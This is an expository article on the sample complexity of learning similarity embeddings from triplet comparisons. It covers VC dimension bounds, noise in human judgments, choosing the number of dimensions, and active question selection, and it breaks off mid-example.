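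This argument considers only questions in which the new item is the anchor. Questions with other anchors also restrict its position and might determine which side of some walls it is on. The n³ result still holds if at least one question has an answer that can't be inferred from all the others, because a random sample has to contain half of all the questions to have an even chance of including that one. Such a question always exists, because if the items move gradually towards an arrangement with different answers, some answer has to change first, while all the others are still the same.

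There are probably many more such questions. If each of the 32 items had five of its own, 160 in total, a random sample would need all but about 64 of the 14,880 questions to have a 50% chance of including all 160.

### Getting most comparisons right

We can predict some answers from others only if the answers restrict one another. If maps can fit every possible pattern of answers to a set of questions, knowing all but one of those answers doesn't help predict the last. The *VC dimension* is the size of the largest such set, and it governs how many examples learning requires.

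Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning*, worked out the VC dimension for triplets. Their example has four pictures: a cat, a rat, a plane and a train. Maps can fit all four patterns of answers to these two questions:

- Is the cat more like the plane or the train?
- Is the rat more like the plane or the train?

A person might be asked whether a cat is more like a rat or a plane, a plane or a train, and a rat or a train. Points in a similarity space can't fit every combination of answers to these three questions. If the cat is closer to the rat than to the plane, and closer to the plane than to the train, it must also be closer to the rat than to the train.

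Circular answers like these limit the VC dimension even without a map. Thirty-two items have 496 distances between them. We can draw each distance as a dot and each question as a line joining the two distances it compares. If the lines form a loop, one pattern of answers would make every distance in the loop smaller than the next, which is impossible. A drawing with 496 dots and no loops has at most 495 lines, so the VC dimension is at most 495. For n items, this limit is of order n².

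When there are many items, restricting the map to a few dimensions lowers the limit. There are 2^m patterns of answers to m questions, but by the sign-pattern bound, maps of n items in d dimensions can produce at most (8em/nd)^(nd) of them, where e is about 2.72. Maps therefore cannot produce every pattern once m exceeds about 7.3nd. For 1,000 items in five dimensions, this threshold is about 36,600 questions, far below the loop limit of 499,499. For 32 items in five dimensions, the threshold is 1,170, which is above the loop limit, so the loop limit applies.

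For the lower bound, Alon and colleagues found a set of (d − 1)(n − d) questions for which every possible pattern of answers fits some map. They place d items at distance 1 from the origin, one along each axis, and use the remaining n − d items as anchors. For each anchor, d − 1 questions ask whether it is more like the item on the first axis or the item on one of the other axes. The anchor's first coordinate is always ½. Its coordinate on the other axis is 0 if the answer is "the first" and 1 if it is "the other". Each answer sets a different coordinate, so any combination of answers is possible. With 32 items in five dimensions, this gives 4 × 27 = 108 questions, so the VC dimension is between 108 and 495.

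Together, the two limits give a VC dimension of order min(nd, n²). The same rate holds for comparisons of any two distances, even though there are far more of them. It also holds for cosine similarity, which compares the directions of items from the origin. If the items form a tree, such as a hierarchy of animals, the number of answers needed is between order n and order n log n and does not depend on dimension.

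The number of answers needed also depends on how accurate the predictions must be. Let ε be the share of new answers that the map may get wrong. Alon and colleagues show that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number is of order nd/ε if some map fits the person's answers perfectly. If no map does, for example because the person makes mistakes, the number is of order nd/ε², where ε is now the error allowed beyond that of the best map.

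The difference arises because a single contradicting answer rules out a map if the person never errs. A map that is wrong on a share ε of questions is first contradicted after about 1/ε answers, on average. If the person sometimes errs, even the best map mispredicts some answers, so the researcher has to compare error rates. After m answers, the measured accuracy of a map that is right 75% of the time is typically off by about 0.43/√m. That is five percentage points after 75 answers and one point after 1,875.

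For 32 items in five dimensions, nd is 160. If the unknown multiplier were 1, an ε of 10% would require 1,600 answers if none contained errors and 16,000 if some did. An ε of 1% would require 16,000 answers without errors and 1.6 million with them.

These results hold however the researcher samples the questions, as long as the new questions come from the same source. They don't guarantee that a map fitted to comparisons of animals with furniture will predict comparisons among animals. Alon and colleagues also tested the growth rate by training an image-recognition network on triplets from four standard image collections, and the error rates were close to those predicted. This supports the theory of learning from triplets, but not the assumption that people's judgments come from a map.

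The counts also assume that the researcher finds the best-fitting map, which can be extremely hard. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) shows that it is computationally intractable in general to distinguish triplet collections where some map satisfies nearly all the triplets from those where no map does noticeably better than random placement, which satisfies about half. The proof uses triplets that all share one anchor, so each answer only puts one item ahead of another. Finding a good map then becomes the old problem of ranking items from partly contradictory comparisons.

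The proof also assumed the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about the difficulty of approximation. The result concerns only the worst possible collections of triplets. In practice, popular fitting methods usually satisfy nearly all the triplets they are given, according to a survey cited in *Optimal VC Dimension of Contrastive Learning with Margin* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026).

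### The last undecided answers are near ties

If the questions are chosen at random, it takes on the order of n³ judgments to get every triplet right for n items, but only on the order of nd to get, say, 99% of them right in d dimensions. The few triplets that stay undecided for so long are nearly all ones in which two items are almost equally similar to the third.

The four pictures show this on a small scale. Suppose that a person's map has the rat at 0, the cat at 1, the plane at 3 and the train at 10. A researcher knows only that the person finds the cat more like the rat than the plane, and happens to choose a map that swaps the cat and the rat but is otherwise correct. This lucky choice gets 10 of the 12 possible questions right. Its two mistakes are typical because they involve distances that are close to each other. The map puts the rat nearer than the cat to both the plane and the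 train, but the cat is truly nearer, at 2 rather than 3 from the plane and 9 rather than 10 from the train.

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, calculated how quickly questions that earlier answers leave undecided become rare as items are added. They assume that the researcher knows the positions of all the items except the anchor. Suppose 31 items in five dimensions are already ranked by their similarity to the anchor, and a 32nd is added. Each possible ranking of the 31 items corresponds to a region where the anchor could be. The boundary between points closer to the new item and points closer to any one of the others passes through only 1.3% of these regions. If the anchor is equally likely to be in any region, the earlier answers settle which of the two items is closer to it 98.7% of the time. With k items already ranked in d dimensions, the undecided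 share shrinks roughly as d/k².

A researcher can rank a small random group of items and infer most of the remaining comparisons. Jamieson and Nowak show that if the ranking of m items is correct, any ranking of all n items that agrees with it and is possible on a d-dimensional map gets, on average, a share of the pairs wrong that is of order d/m². Ignoring the constant factor, ranking 100 of 1,000 items in five dimensions would leave about 250 of the 499,500 pairs wrong. The share doesn't depend on n, so a larger collection doesn't need a larger group for the same accuracy. To get every pair right, however, m has to grow as n does, because the number of pairs grows with n².

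Arias-Castro has a related result for when none of the positions are known. If every question involves a comparison with a set of landmark items, and the landmarks fill the region more and more densely, any map that satisfies those comparisons gets all the others approximately right.

A researcher needs on the order of n³ random answers if near ties matter, and on the order of nd otherwise. Near ties rarely matter in a study of one person, because someone who finds two items almost equally similar to a third may well answer differently the next day, and then there is hardly a correct answer to recover.

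### Counting only the clear questions

If near ties are the reason recovery takes so many judgments, one can leave them out. A question is clear if the larger of its two distances is more than 1 + α times the smaller, and the threshold 1 + α is called the *margin*. Arvanitakis and colleagues proved that, for α up to 1, the VC dimension for clear questions is at most of order n/α², whatever the dimension of the map. This solved a problem that Alon and colleagues had left open. The best earlier bound had an extra factor of log n.

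The proof starts with a map that satisfies a set of clear triplets and projects it onto a line in a random direction, keeping only each item's position along that line. The longer of two distances from an anchor usually remains longer, but not always. Arvanitakis and colleagues show that each triplet still holds with a probability of at least (2/π) × arctan(1 + α), which is at least ½ + α/5. If one distance is twice the other (α = 1), for example, the probability is at least 70%. Some direction must do at least as well as the average, so there is a line that satisfies at least a share ½ + α/5 of the triplets.

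The second step is to show that positions on a line can't fit many arbitrary answers, because n items on a line have only n coordinates. Suppose that coin flips decide the answers to m triplets. If m exceeds a fixed multiple of n/α², then for some outcome of the flips, every arrangement of the items on a line satisfies less than a ½ + α/5 share of the answers.

If maps with many dimensions could fit every pattern of answers to those m triplets with the margin, they could also fit that pattern of coin flips. Flattening the map would then produce a line that satisfies at least a share ½ + α/5 of the answers, which the second step ruled out. So m can't exceed a fixed multiple of n/α².

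For a map with few dimensions, this helps only when α is large, because n/α² is smaller than the ordinary limit of order nd only when α is above 1/√d, which is about 0.45 in five dimensions. In the example, nd is 160, while n/α² is 128 for α = 0.5, 800 for α = 0.2 and 3,200 for α = 0.1. The matching lower bound also applies only when α is at least 1/√d and at least 1/√n.

The result matters more when the map has hundreds of dimensions. With 512 dimensions and α = 0.2, it reduces the answers needed per item from 512 to 25, ignoring multipliers. But clear questions can be rare in so many dimensions. If items are spread evenly in all directions, random distances in 500 dimensions typically differ from their average by only about 3%, so almost no question would have a margin of 1.2. The theorem is useful for such maps only if the items form groups or vary mostly in a few directions.

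Arvanitakis and colleagues also tested whether extra dimensions increase error in practice. They generated artificial items in 50 dimensions, kept only triplets with α = 0.2, and fitted maps with 16, 64 and 256 dimensions to up to 100,000 of them. The error on new clear triplets was almost the same for all three maps. Choosing too many dimensions may therefore add little error on clear questions, though they didn't test near ties or inconsistent answers.

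### Recovering the coordinates

Ellenberg and Jain divide the recovery of coordinates into two problems: how many answers it takes to determine all the comparisons, and how precisely all the comparisons determine the points. If a person never errs, more answers can locate the points only up to a limit, because even the complete set is consistent with a range of positions.

A person who errs reveals more, provided that the researcher knows the link function. Jain and colleagues have an explicit bound for this case. It concerns the excess risk, which is how much the fitted map's average loss on new answers exceeds that of the true map. With m random answers, it is at most

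8Lγ × √(18dn ln n / m) + Lγ × √(288 ln(2/δ) / m).

The other symbols are as follows:

- L is the steepest slope of the loss, which is 1 for the logistic loss.
- γ is the largest squared distance of any item from the centre of the map.
- δ is the probability that the bound fails.

For a fixed excess risk, the number of answers therefore grows like dn log n.

Unlike prediction, recovering distances requires a link function. Jain and colleagues show that the average squared error in the centred distances, which are the squared distances minus their overall average, shrinks at least as fast as √(dn log n / m). Their eigenvalue formula then restores the average, so the complete map converges to the true one. But they give no rate for this last step, so researchers can't use the result to calculate how accurate the coordinates are after a given number of answers.

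Jain, Mason and Nowak (2017), in *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics*, noticed that the factor d in the earlier count was unnecessary. If every item lies within a fixed distance of the centre, order γn log n answers are enough for prediction in any number of dimensions. They also supplied the missing rate for recovering the map. The table of dot products between items determines the coordinates up to rotation and reflection, and the average squared error in that table shrinks at least as fast as √(γn log n / m).

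The dimension still matters. In this result, the average squared entry of the table is γ²/d, so the entries shrink as dimensions are added, and the same error becomes larger relative to them. By the same formula, keeping the error at a fixed fraction of the entries takes order d²n log n answers.

*Landmark Ordinal Embedding* measures the error in the coordinates after shifting and rotating the estimated map to best fit the true one. Alon and colleagues give the number of judgments it needs to keep this error below a constant as order d⁸n log n. With a multiplier of 1, that is about 43 million judgments for 32 items in five dimensions. The method was designed for speed with very large collections, and the eighth power probably comes more from the proof than from the difficulty of the task.

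### From growth rates to actual counts

The explicit bound of Jain and colleagues can be turned into a number. Take L = γ = 1 and an excess risk of 0.1, which is modest given that pure guessing has a logistic loss of 0.69. The first term alone requires

m = (8/0.1)² × 18 × 555 ≈ 64 million answers.

Including the second term, with a 5% chance of failure, raises the number of answers from 64 million to about 69 million. Collecting 64 million answers would mean asking each of the 14,880 questions about 4,300 times. At four seconds per answer, this would take one person about eight years without a break.

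The number is the product of three factors. The first, dn ln n, is 555. The second is 100, because the bound depends on the square of the excess risk. The third is 1,152, from the constants in the proof (8² × 18). Without that third factor, the count would be 55,500. The bound has to cover every map within the limits and every pattern of errors, and each step of the proof loosens it further to keep the formula simple.

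The bound for centred distances is much worse. With the logistic link and the same settings, an average squared error of 0.1 would require more than 10¹⁷ answers under this bound. People answer very easy questions almost the same way every time, so it is hard to tell from their answers how large the difference in distance is. The proof treats every question as if it were the worst such case.

| Goal, for 32 items in five dimensions | Growth | Count if the multiplier is 1 | What the proofs establish |
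|---|---|---|---|
| Every comparison, best possible questions | at least dn log n | 555 | at least 714 |
| Every comparison, random questions | n³ | 32,768 | a large share of the 14,880 questions |
| 90% of new answers, no errors | nd/ε | 1,600 | growth only |
| Within 10 points of the best map, with errors | nd/ε² | 16,000 | growth only |
| Average loss within 0.1 of the true map's, with errors | dn log n/ε² | 55,500 | 64 million are enough |
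| Centred distances, average squared error of 0.1 | dn log n/ε² | 55,500 | over 10¹⁷ are enough |

A figure such as "64 million are enough" is an upper bound on the number of judgments needed. The true requirement could be thousands of times smaller, and for prediction it almost certainly is. The theory is therefore reliable for how fast the number grows, but it doesn't give a usable count.

Researchers sometimes treat the growth rate as a count of the judgments needed. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) calculated nd log2 n for 128 items in 30 dimensions and concluded that they needed at least 26,900 judgments. They collected 35,000 from each language model they tested. With natural logarithms, the same formula gives 18,600, and the theory provides no reason to prefer either figure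 because both versions express the same growth rate. Their sample may well have been large enough, but the formula can't show that.

Growth rates are more useful for comparing studies because the unknown multiplier cancels. Under a dn log n rule, 64 items should take about 2.4 times as many answers as 32 items in the same number of dimensions, although there are more than eight times as many possible questions. Doubling the dimensions doubles the number of answers needed. Halving the permitted error doubles that number if the person never errs and quadruples it if they do. A researcher can estimate the multiplier in a small pilot study, by checking how held-out accuracy rises with the number of answers, and then use the growth rate to plan a larger study.

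## Why real studies need more answers than the formulas suggest

Haghiri and colleagues advise psychologists to start with between dn log n and 2dn log n answers, but experience with online studies suggests a much higher number. Sievert, Nowak and Rogers (2023) write in *Efficiently Learning Relative Similarity Embeddings with Crowdsourcing* that researchers typically need about 10,000 answers to accurately map 50 chemistry molecules in two dimensions, and would probably need about 35,000 for 100 molecules in three.

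| | 50 items, d = 2 | 100 items, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| dn ln n | 391 | 1,382 |
| dn log2 n | 564 | 1,993 |
| 2dn log2 n | 1,129 | 3,986 |
| Sievert and colleagues | 10,000 | 35,000 |
| Their count divided by dn ln n | 25.6 | 25.3 |

The two ratios in the last row agree only because Sievert and colleagues got the 35,000 by scaling up the 10,000 with the growth rate, so the row contains just one observation. They also don't define how accurate the map had to be. Haghiri and colleagues offer their formula as a starting point and suggest collecting more answers if time allows. In their laboratory experiment, with 100 images and an assumed three dimensions, the formula gave about 2,000 answers, and they collected 6,000 from each person.

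Much of the gap exists even when every answer is correct. Lohaus and colleagues simulated error-free answers about 50 points in two dimensions, the same size as the molecule map. By their measure of uncertainty, roughly 10dn log n answers were enough, which is about 3,900 with natural logarithms. So the multiplier that the growth rate leaves out is about ten here. Getting from 3,900 to 10,000 takes only another factor of 2.6. This split is rough because the two groups probably had different standards for a good map, but human inconsistency doesn't have to explain the whole factor of 25.

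### What an inconsistent answer is worth

An answer that is always right settles a question with two equally likely outcomes, which is worth one bit. Suppose instead that the person is right 75% of the time. After the answer, one outcome has a probability of 0.75 and the other 0.25, so the remaining uncertainty is

0.75 × log2(1/0.75) + 0.25 × log2(1/0.25) = 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 bits.

The answer has removed only 0.19 bits. It therefore takes at least 5.3 such answers to replace one error-free bit.

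| Share of answers that are right | Bits per answer | Answers per error-free bit |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 34 |
| 55% | 0.007 | 138 |

Recovering every comparison among 32 items in five dimensions takes at least 714 answers if the person makes no errors, and at least about 3,800 if each answer has a 75% chance of being right.

When two distances are close, doubling a person's noise roughly halves their lead over guessing. Halving that lead, for example from ten percentage points to five, divides the information in each answer by four, so making up for the added noise takes about four times as many answers. This fits the simulations of Künstle, von Luxburg and Wichmann (2022) in *Estimating the perceived dimension of psychophysical stimuli using triplet accuracy*, where doubling the number of answers did not make up for doubling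 the noise. They recommend reducing the noise first, with a controlled laboratory and longer training.

Answers with the same average accuracy can carry different amounts of information. If every answer has a 75% chance of being correct, each is worth 0.19 bits. If half of the questions are certain and the other half are coin flips, the average accuracy is still 75%, but the average answer is worth 0.5 bits, and all of that information comes from the certain questions.

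Real answers seem to lie between these extremes. Filip, Lukavský and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials*, showed videos of 30 wood samples to 56 online participants and had four people answer each of 1,218 anchored questions. All four agreed on 47% of the questions, split three to one on 36% and split evenly on 17%. With the same overall agreement, they would have split three to one on about 42% of questions if all were equally hard, and on about 30% if every question were either certain or a coin flip. The observed 36% is halfway between these two figures.

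### Repeating a question or asking a new one

Suppose a researcher can collect three more answers, each right 75% of the time. Asking three new questions provides up to 0.57 bits of information, while asking one question three times provides only 0.45 bits, because the later answers partly repeat what the first showed. New questions are therefore better when the only aim is to fit a map, and the fit can combine their answers because they all depend on the same coordinates.

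Repeats are still necessary, because without them a researcher can't tell how consistent people are, or how accurate any map could be. The share of answers used for repeats varies greatly between studies. Bockes, Hebart and Lingnau (2025), in *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions*, collected 40,000 of their 1.25 million online answers by asking 1,000 questions 40 times each. Filip and colleagues asked every question four times, so three quarters of their 4,872 answers were repeats.

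### How consistent people are

Haghiri and colleagues measured how consistently individuals judged distorted versions of one landscape photograph. They asked three people the same 2,000 questions three times each, in shuffled order to hide the repetition. The three contradicted themselves on 9.2%, 9.8% and 11% of the questions. Haghiri and colleagues concluded that any map would get at least 10% of answers wrong, so their own maps' 15% error looked close to the best possible.

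That conclusion attributes too much of the maps' error to people's inconsistent answers. A map that always predicts a person's more frequent answer is wrong only when the person gives the other one. Suppose the person answers some questions at random and is certain on the rest. Three random answers agree a quarter of the time, so contradictions on 10% of questions imply random answers on about 13%. A map would get half of those wrong, or 6.7% of all questions. If every question has the same small chance of error instead, that chance is about 3.5%. The unavoidable error is therefore between 3.5% and 6.7%, and more than half of the maps' error must have another cause.

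Agreement between people is lower. Bockes and colleagues showed participants one-second videos of human actions and asked them to pick the odd one out. Choices were 69.6% consistent among 20 participants in the laboratory and 57.3% consistent online, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The laboratory and online figures aren't directly comparable, because the laboratory questions used only 48 of the 768 videos. Both figures also reflect real differences of opinion as well as carelessness, and only carelessness counts as noise when mapping one person.

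In the wood study, two people who answered the same question agreed about 70% of the time. Filip and colleagues put the noise ceiling, the best accuracy any model could reach, at 82%. They averaged the size of the majority over all questions, which overestimates the ceiling when each question has so few answers. With four people per question, this method would give 69% even if everyone guessed.

Some researchers keep only the questions on which people agree. According to *Music Similarity Estimation from Jukebox Embeddings* (2026), the creators of a collection of 4,000 music triplets removed those with low agreement, leaving 879. These make a good test set, but accuracy on them won't carry over to ordinary questions.

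Online studies also lose answers because some participants are careless. Bockes and colleagues discarded 38% of their answers, mainly because people had answered too fast or kept choosing the same position on the screen. At that rate, a study must collect about 16,000 answers to get 10,000 usable ones. The losses were smaller in *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex*, at 14% and 17% in its two triplet tasks.

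### When nobody knows the number of dimensions

Every formula contains d, which the researcher learns only from the answers. Filip and colleagues expected three to five dimensions for wood and used the rule of Haghiri and colleagues to plan for 900 to 1,500 different questions. Their best model had nine dimensions, for which the same rule gives about 2,650. The comparison is loose, because their model describes each sample by a few non-negative properties instead of placing it on a map where distance represents dissimilarity. But with any model, the researcher has to plan the number of questions before knowing d.

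A fit with too few dimensions has to misplace some items. Suppose 12 hues lie evenly spaced on a circle, and a researcher who expects one dimension cuts the circle open into a line. Leaving out exact ties, the line still gives the right answer to 82% of the anchored questions. It is right every time for the two hues in the middle, but only half the time for the two at the ends, which is no better than guessing, because some of their true neighbours are at the opposite end.

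*Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* covers the worst case. It shows that, for any D of at least 240, some collections of answers fit a D-dimensional map perfectly, yet no map below a certain fraction of D dimensions does noticeably better than guessing. The proof uses random answers, few enough that they don't contradict one another. A smaller map fails on them because they have no pattern for it to pick up. Human answers do have patterns, so a smaller map should usually lose less accuracy, as it does with the line of hues.

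A map with too many dimensions can fit the mistakes in a person's answers. Künstle and colleagues simulated noisy answers about 60 items in three dimensions. As they added dimensions to the fitted map, accuracy kept rising on the answers used for fitting but peaked at three dimensions on held-out answers. The extra dimensions did little harm when there were more answers, and the peak became too flat to see when the answers were noisier.

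A flat peak is a problem for anyone who simply picks the d with the highest held-out accuracy. With 1,000 held-out answers and an accuracy of 80%, chance alone typically moves the result by 1.3 percentage points, and the gain from one more dimension may be smaller than that. Künstle and colleagues therefore propose a hypothesis test:

1. Split the answers into ten parts, fit a map to nine of them and measure its accuracy on the tenth. Do this for each part in turn.
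2. Repeat with ten different random splits, which gives 100 accuracies for each number of dimensions.
3. Test whether going from d to d + 1 dimensions raises the average accuracy.
4. Choose the smallest d at which another dimension brings no significant gain.

The 100 accuracies are not independent, because the fits share most of their data. An ordinary t-test would divide the average gain by √(1/100), or 0.1, times its standard deviation. The corrected test replaces 0.1 with √(1/100 + 1/9), or 0.35. If adding a dimension raises accuracy by one point on average, with a standard deviation of two points, the test statistic falls from 5 to 1.4 and the gain is no longer significant. Künstle and colleagues also use a stricter significance threshold because they test several dimensions in a row.

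Their test found the true number of dimensions in 73% of 81 simulations, and in 25 of the 27 with low noise. Whenever it was wrong, it chose too few, so researchers should treat its result as a lower bound. For the landscape images, the test found two dimensions for two people and three for the third, although the software that distorted the images had three settings.

The test is of little use when there are many dimensions. Ten points cover a line about as densely as 100 cover a square, and each further dimension multiplies the number of points needed by ten. Künstle and colleagues consider it practically impossible to tell 50 dimensions from 60.

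There may be no true number of dimensions to find. Gauthaman and Bonner (2025), in *Shared high-dimensional latent structure in the neural and mental representations of objects*, reanalysed a 66-dimensional embedding of the THINGS objects, fitted to about 4.7 million odd-one-out answers. They replaced its correlated dimensions with uncorrelated ones, ordered by variance, or how much the objects differ along each dimension. The variance followed a power law, shrinking steadily from one dimension to the next, with no point where it dropped to nothing. For illustration, if the variance of the r-th dimension were proportional to 1/r, the first five of the 66 would hold 48% of the total, and the last 33 would still hold 14%.

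Gauthaman and Bonner expect the pattern to continue well beyond 66 dimensions with a less restrictive fitting method, though they haven't tested this. If they are right, the d a researcher finds depends on the number of answers, because more data reveals more small dimensions. It also depends on the fitting method. Bockes and colleagues report 28 dimensions for human actions and note that the number varies with how strongly the method penalises large coordinates. Twenty refits with the same penalty but different random starts averaged 26.65 dimensions.

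Both embeddings pool judgments from thousands of people, so they don't show that one person's similarity space has that many dimensions. Künstle and colleagues warn that pooling can produce a "super-space" that combines the criteria different people use.

### How certain a map is

A finished map looks equally precise whether it was built from 500 answers or 50,000. Lohaus and colleagues describe two ways to estimate how uncertain the positions of its points are.

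The *bootstrap* refits the map to random parts of the data. Researchers in one study drew 40% of the answers, fitted a map, and did this 20 times. Each map had its own size and orientation, so they rotated and rescaled the maps to match one of the 20. If a distance varies little from map to map, the answers determine it well.

The *Bayesian* method starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible map before any answers are collected. Lohaus and colleagues assumed that the coordinates follow a bell curve, which mainly sets the scale. The link function then gives the probability of the observed answers on each map. Multiplying this by the prior shows how plausible the map is given the answers. Nobody can list every map, so a computer moves randomly among them, starting from the best fit and visiting plausible maps more often. Lohaus and colleagues sampled 500 maps this way.

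Either method yields an average and a standard deviation for each distance. Write a_ij and s_ij for the average and standard deviation of the distance from i to j. The probability that i is closer to j than to k is then

Φ((a_ik − a_ij) / (s_ik + s_ij)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the distance to j averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the distance to k averages 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the result is Φ(1), or 84%. It would be simpler to count the maps on which j is closer, but this gave poor results because it ignores how much closer j is.

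A researcher can use these probabilities to withhold predictions near 50%, which lowers the error rate among the rest. The probabilities can also help in choosing the number of dimensions, d. Uncertainty rises with too few dimensions because the answers conflict, and with too many because the answers constrain the points too little. In a simulation with three true dimensions, the bootstrap's average uncertainty was lowest at three, while the loss on the fitted answers kept falling as dimensions were added.

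Both methods measure only the uncertainty that comes from having few or noisy answers. If the link function is wrong, or if the person's judgments don't come from a single map, every refitted map will contain the same mistake, so the maps may agree closely despite being wrong.

### Answers that no single map fits

The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in the 1970s that distance is a poor model of similarity. Distance is the same in both directions, but people are more willing to say that North Korea is like China than that China is like North Korea.

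Anchored questions can make this asymmetry undetectable. Suppose that the similarity of i to j is minus their distance, plus a bonus b_j for how prominent j is. An anchored question compares two similarities of i, so adding b_i to both changes no answer, but it makes the similarity of i to j equal the similarity of j to i. The person's answers are therefore exactly those of someone with symmetric similarities, for whom prominent items are closer to everything. Collecting more answers would make the estimate of China's position more precise without correcting its error.

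Tversky's other objection was that similarity depends on context. When people had to say which country was most like Austria, they tended to choose Sweden if the other options were Poland and Hungary, but Hungary if the other options were Sweden and Norway. Part of this shift could be due to people choosing Norway who would otherwise have chosen Sweden. Tversky argued that the options change which properties people attend to. The first set divides most naturally by Cold War politics and the second by region.

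Defenders of similarity maps reply that the items stay where they are and attention stretches the space. For example, Austria could be at (0, 0), Sweden at (1, 3) and Hungary at (3, 1), with politics as the first coordinate and region as the second. Attention determines how much weight each coordinate's squared difference gets, and the weighted differences add up to the squared distance between two countries.

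| Weight on politics | Weight on region | Squared distance to Sweden | Squared distance to Hungary | Closer to Austria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 11 | 19 | Sweden |
| 1 | 2 | 19 | 11 | Hungary |

One set of positions now explains both answers, but if the weights can change freely with every question, they could account for either answer and the model would predict nothing. The model makes predictions only if some rule determines the weights or if they stay the same over many questions. With either constraint, it also needs few extra numbers. A map of 32 items in five dimensions has 160 coordinates, and a second set of weights adds only five.

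Shifts in attention may have produced extra dimensions in an experiment that Künstle and colleagues reanalysed. Eight people compared pictures of a dotted surface in which only the slant differed, but the judgments of five of them took two or three dimensions to describe. Künstle and colleagues suggest that some people switched between cues, such as the size of the dots and their density.

### How instructions and tasks change the map

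Some of the clearest evidence comes from studies that tell people what to attend to. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026) gave 695 students sets of three objects from the same 190. Different groups chose the two objects that were most alike in appearance, most alike in use and function, or most likely to occur together. In one practice example, the right choice for the last group was a chick and a tractor, which both belong on a farm, rather than a chick and a parrot, which are both birds. A fixed map can make only one of these pairs the closest.

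For each instruction, one group saw pictures and another saw words. The six groups gave between 17,170 and 29,750 answers each, covering at most 2.6% of the possible sets of three. Kim and colleagues scored each pair of objects by how often people chose that pair when it appeared. The picture and word versions of each instruction gave similar results, so the instruction mattered more than the format. The scores also matched brain activity in other people who only looked at the pictures. The scores for similarity in appearance began to match about 110 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and those for similarity in use after about 160 to 180 milliseconds. These matches suggest that the differences between instructions were not only noise.

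Most triplet studies give no such instruction, so the answers reflect both visual features and meaning, as Hebart and colleagues found for choice tasks in general. The person decides how much each counts, and may decide differently on the next question.

Collecting more answers doesn't remove this kind of error. Suppose that half of the answers come from judging use and half from judging location, that the two criteria disagree on 30% of questions, and that nobody makes a mistake. No single map can then predict more than 85% of the answers. The counts that Alon and colleagues derived for people who err only limit how much worse the fitted map is than the best possible map, so more answers would bring the fitted map closer to 85% but never past it. Using the same instruction throughout helps, as does recording which instruction applied to each answer and fitting separate weights for each instruction.

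Repeating questions helps to detect the problem. A repeat shows the same three items, so the person is likely to attend to the same properties and give the same answer. If people give the same answer to repeats much more often than the map predicts their answers correctly, and collecting more answers no longer raises held-out accuracy, the model is probably at fault.

The landscape images may be such a case. The repeats suggest that a perfect model would have predicted at least 93% of the answers, while the maps predicted about 85%. Adding more than two dimensions mostly didn't help. Künstle and colleagues found that accuracy was only slightly different for fitted and held-out answers, whereas a shortage of data usually produces a large gap. Another 6,000 answers from each person would probably have improved those maps very little.

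## How far choosing the questions reduces the number

In *active selection*, researchers use the answers so far to choose the next question, instead of drawing questions at random. Twenty Questions works this way. If every answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities, 20 answers can identify one thing among about a million.

Similarity questions can be nearly as efficient when the items fall into groups. In *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011) imagine a collection arranged as a tree, like a classification of animals. Suppose the tree ends in 64 groups. With random questions, a new item's group stays unclear until a question happens to include another member of that group, which takes on the order of 64 questions. A researcher who works down the tree from the broadest division to the narrowest needs about six steps.

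### Skipping questions with implied answers

Jamieson and Nowak propose asking a question only if the earlier answers leave it open. Their procedure adds one item at a time and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a comparison that involves the new item.
2. Have a computer look for a map that fits all the earlier answers plus the answer "j", and for another that fits them plus the answer "k".
3. If both maps exist, ask the person. If only one does, record its answer without asking.

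For example, suppose the items lie on a line with B between A and C, and the person says that a new item is more like A than like B. The new item must then also be closer to A than to C, so there is no need to ask for that comparison.

A researcher can also reduce the number of questions by building each ranking one item at a time, comparing each new item first with the middle item in the ranking, then with the middle of the half that remains, and so on. Ranking 31 items by their similarity to one anchor then takes at most 124 questions. Ranking them for all 32 anchors takes at most 3,968, just over a quarter of the 14,880 possible questions. This method doesn't require a map.

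Skipping questions whose answers are already implied reduces the number further. In Jamieson and Nowak's simulations, which used error-free answers about up to 30 items in one, two and three dimensions, their procedure needed far fewer questions than sorting alone. They conjecture that the total grows like dn log n for n items in d dimensions, and they support this with an informal argument. Locating a new item among k earlier ones takes about d log k questions. The procedure must then insert the new item into each earlier item's ranking. Because the new item's position is nearly fixed by then, this takes only about d/k questions for each of the k rankings, or about d in all.

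Step 2 is the weak point because the computer can miss a map that exists, which makes an open question look settled. With three random starts per search, this happened only a few times among the roughly 3,000 questions considered for 30 items. Human errors are more serious. The computer may infer other wrong answers from a single wrong answer, and these mistakes go unnoticed because the person is never asked those questions. Jamieson and Nowak expect that a version that tolerates errors would need on the order of log n times as many questions.

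### Asking for the most expected information

The crowd kernel, the method of Tamuz and colleagues, allows for inconsistent answers from the start. It works in rounds:

1. Ask ten random questions with each item as the anchor, and fit a map.
2. Take one item as the anchor and treat the positions of all the others as exact. The anchor could be at any of those positions. Give each one a probability according to how well it explains the answers about the anchor so far.
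3. For a random sample of pairs, calculate how much an answer would reduce the uncertainty about the anchor's position, on average. Ask about the best pair.
4. After one new question for every item, refit the map and start the next round.

Step 3 needs a rule for how people answer. If s_j and s_k are the squared distances from the anchor to j and k, the crowd kernel gives the answer "j" a probability of s_k / (s_j + s_k). (In practice the formula also includes a small constant that keeps the fitting stable.)

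Suppose earlier answers have narrowed a plum's position to two equally likely places, (0, 0) and (4, 0), leaving one bit of uncertainty. The researcher can ask whether the plum is more like a peach at (1, 0) or a tomato at (3, 0), or whether it is more like a tennis ball at (2, 1) or a candle at (2, −1).

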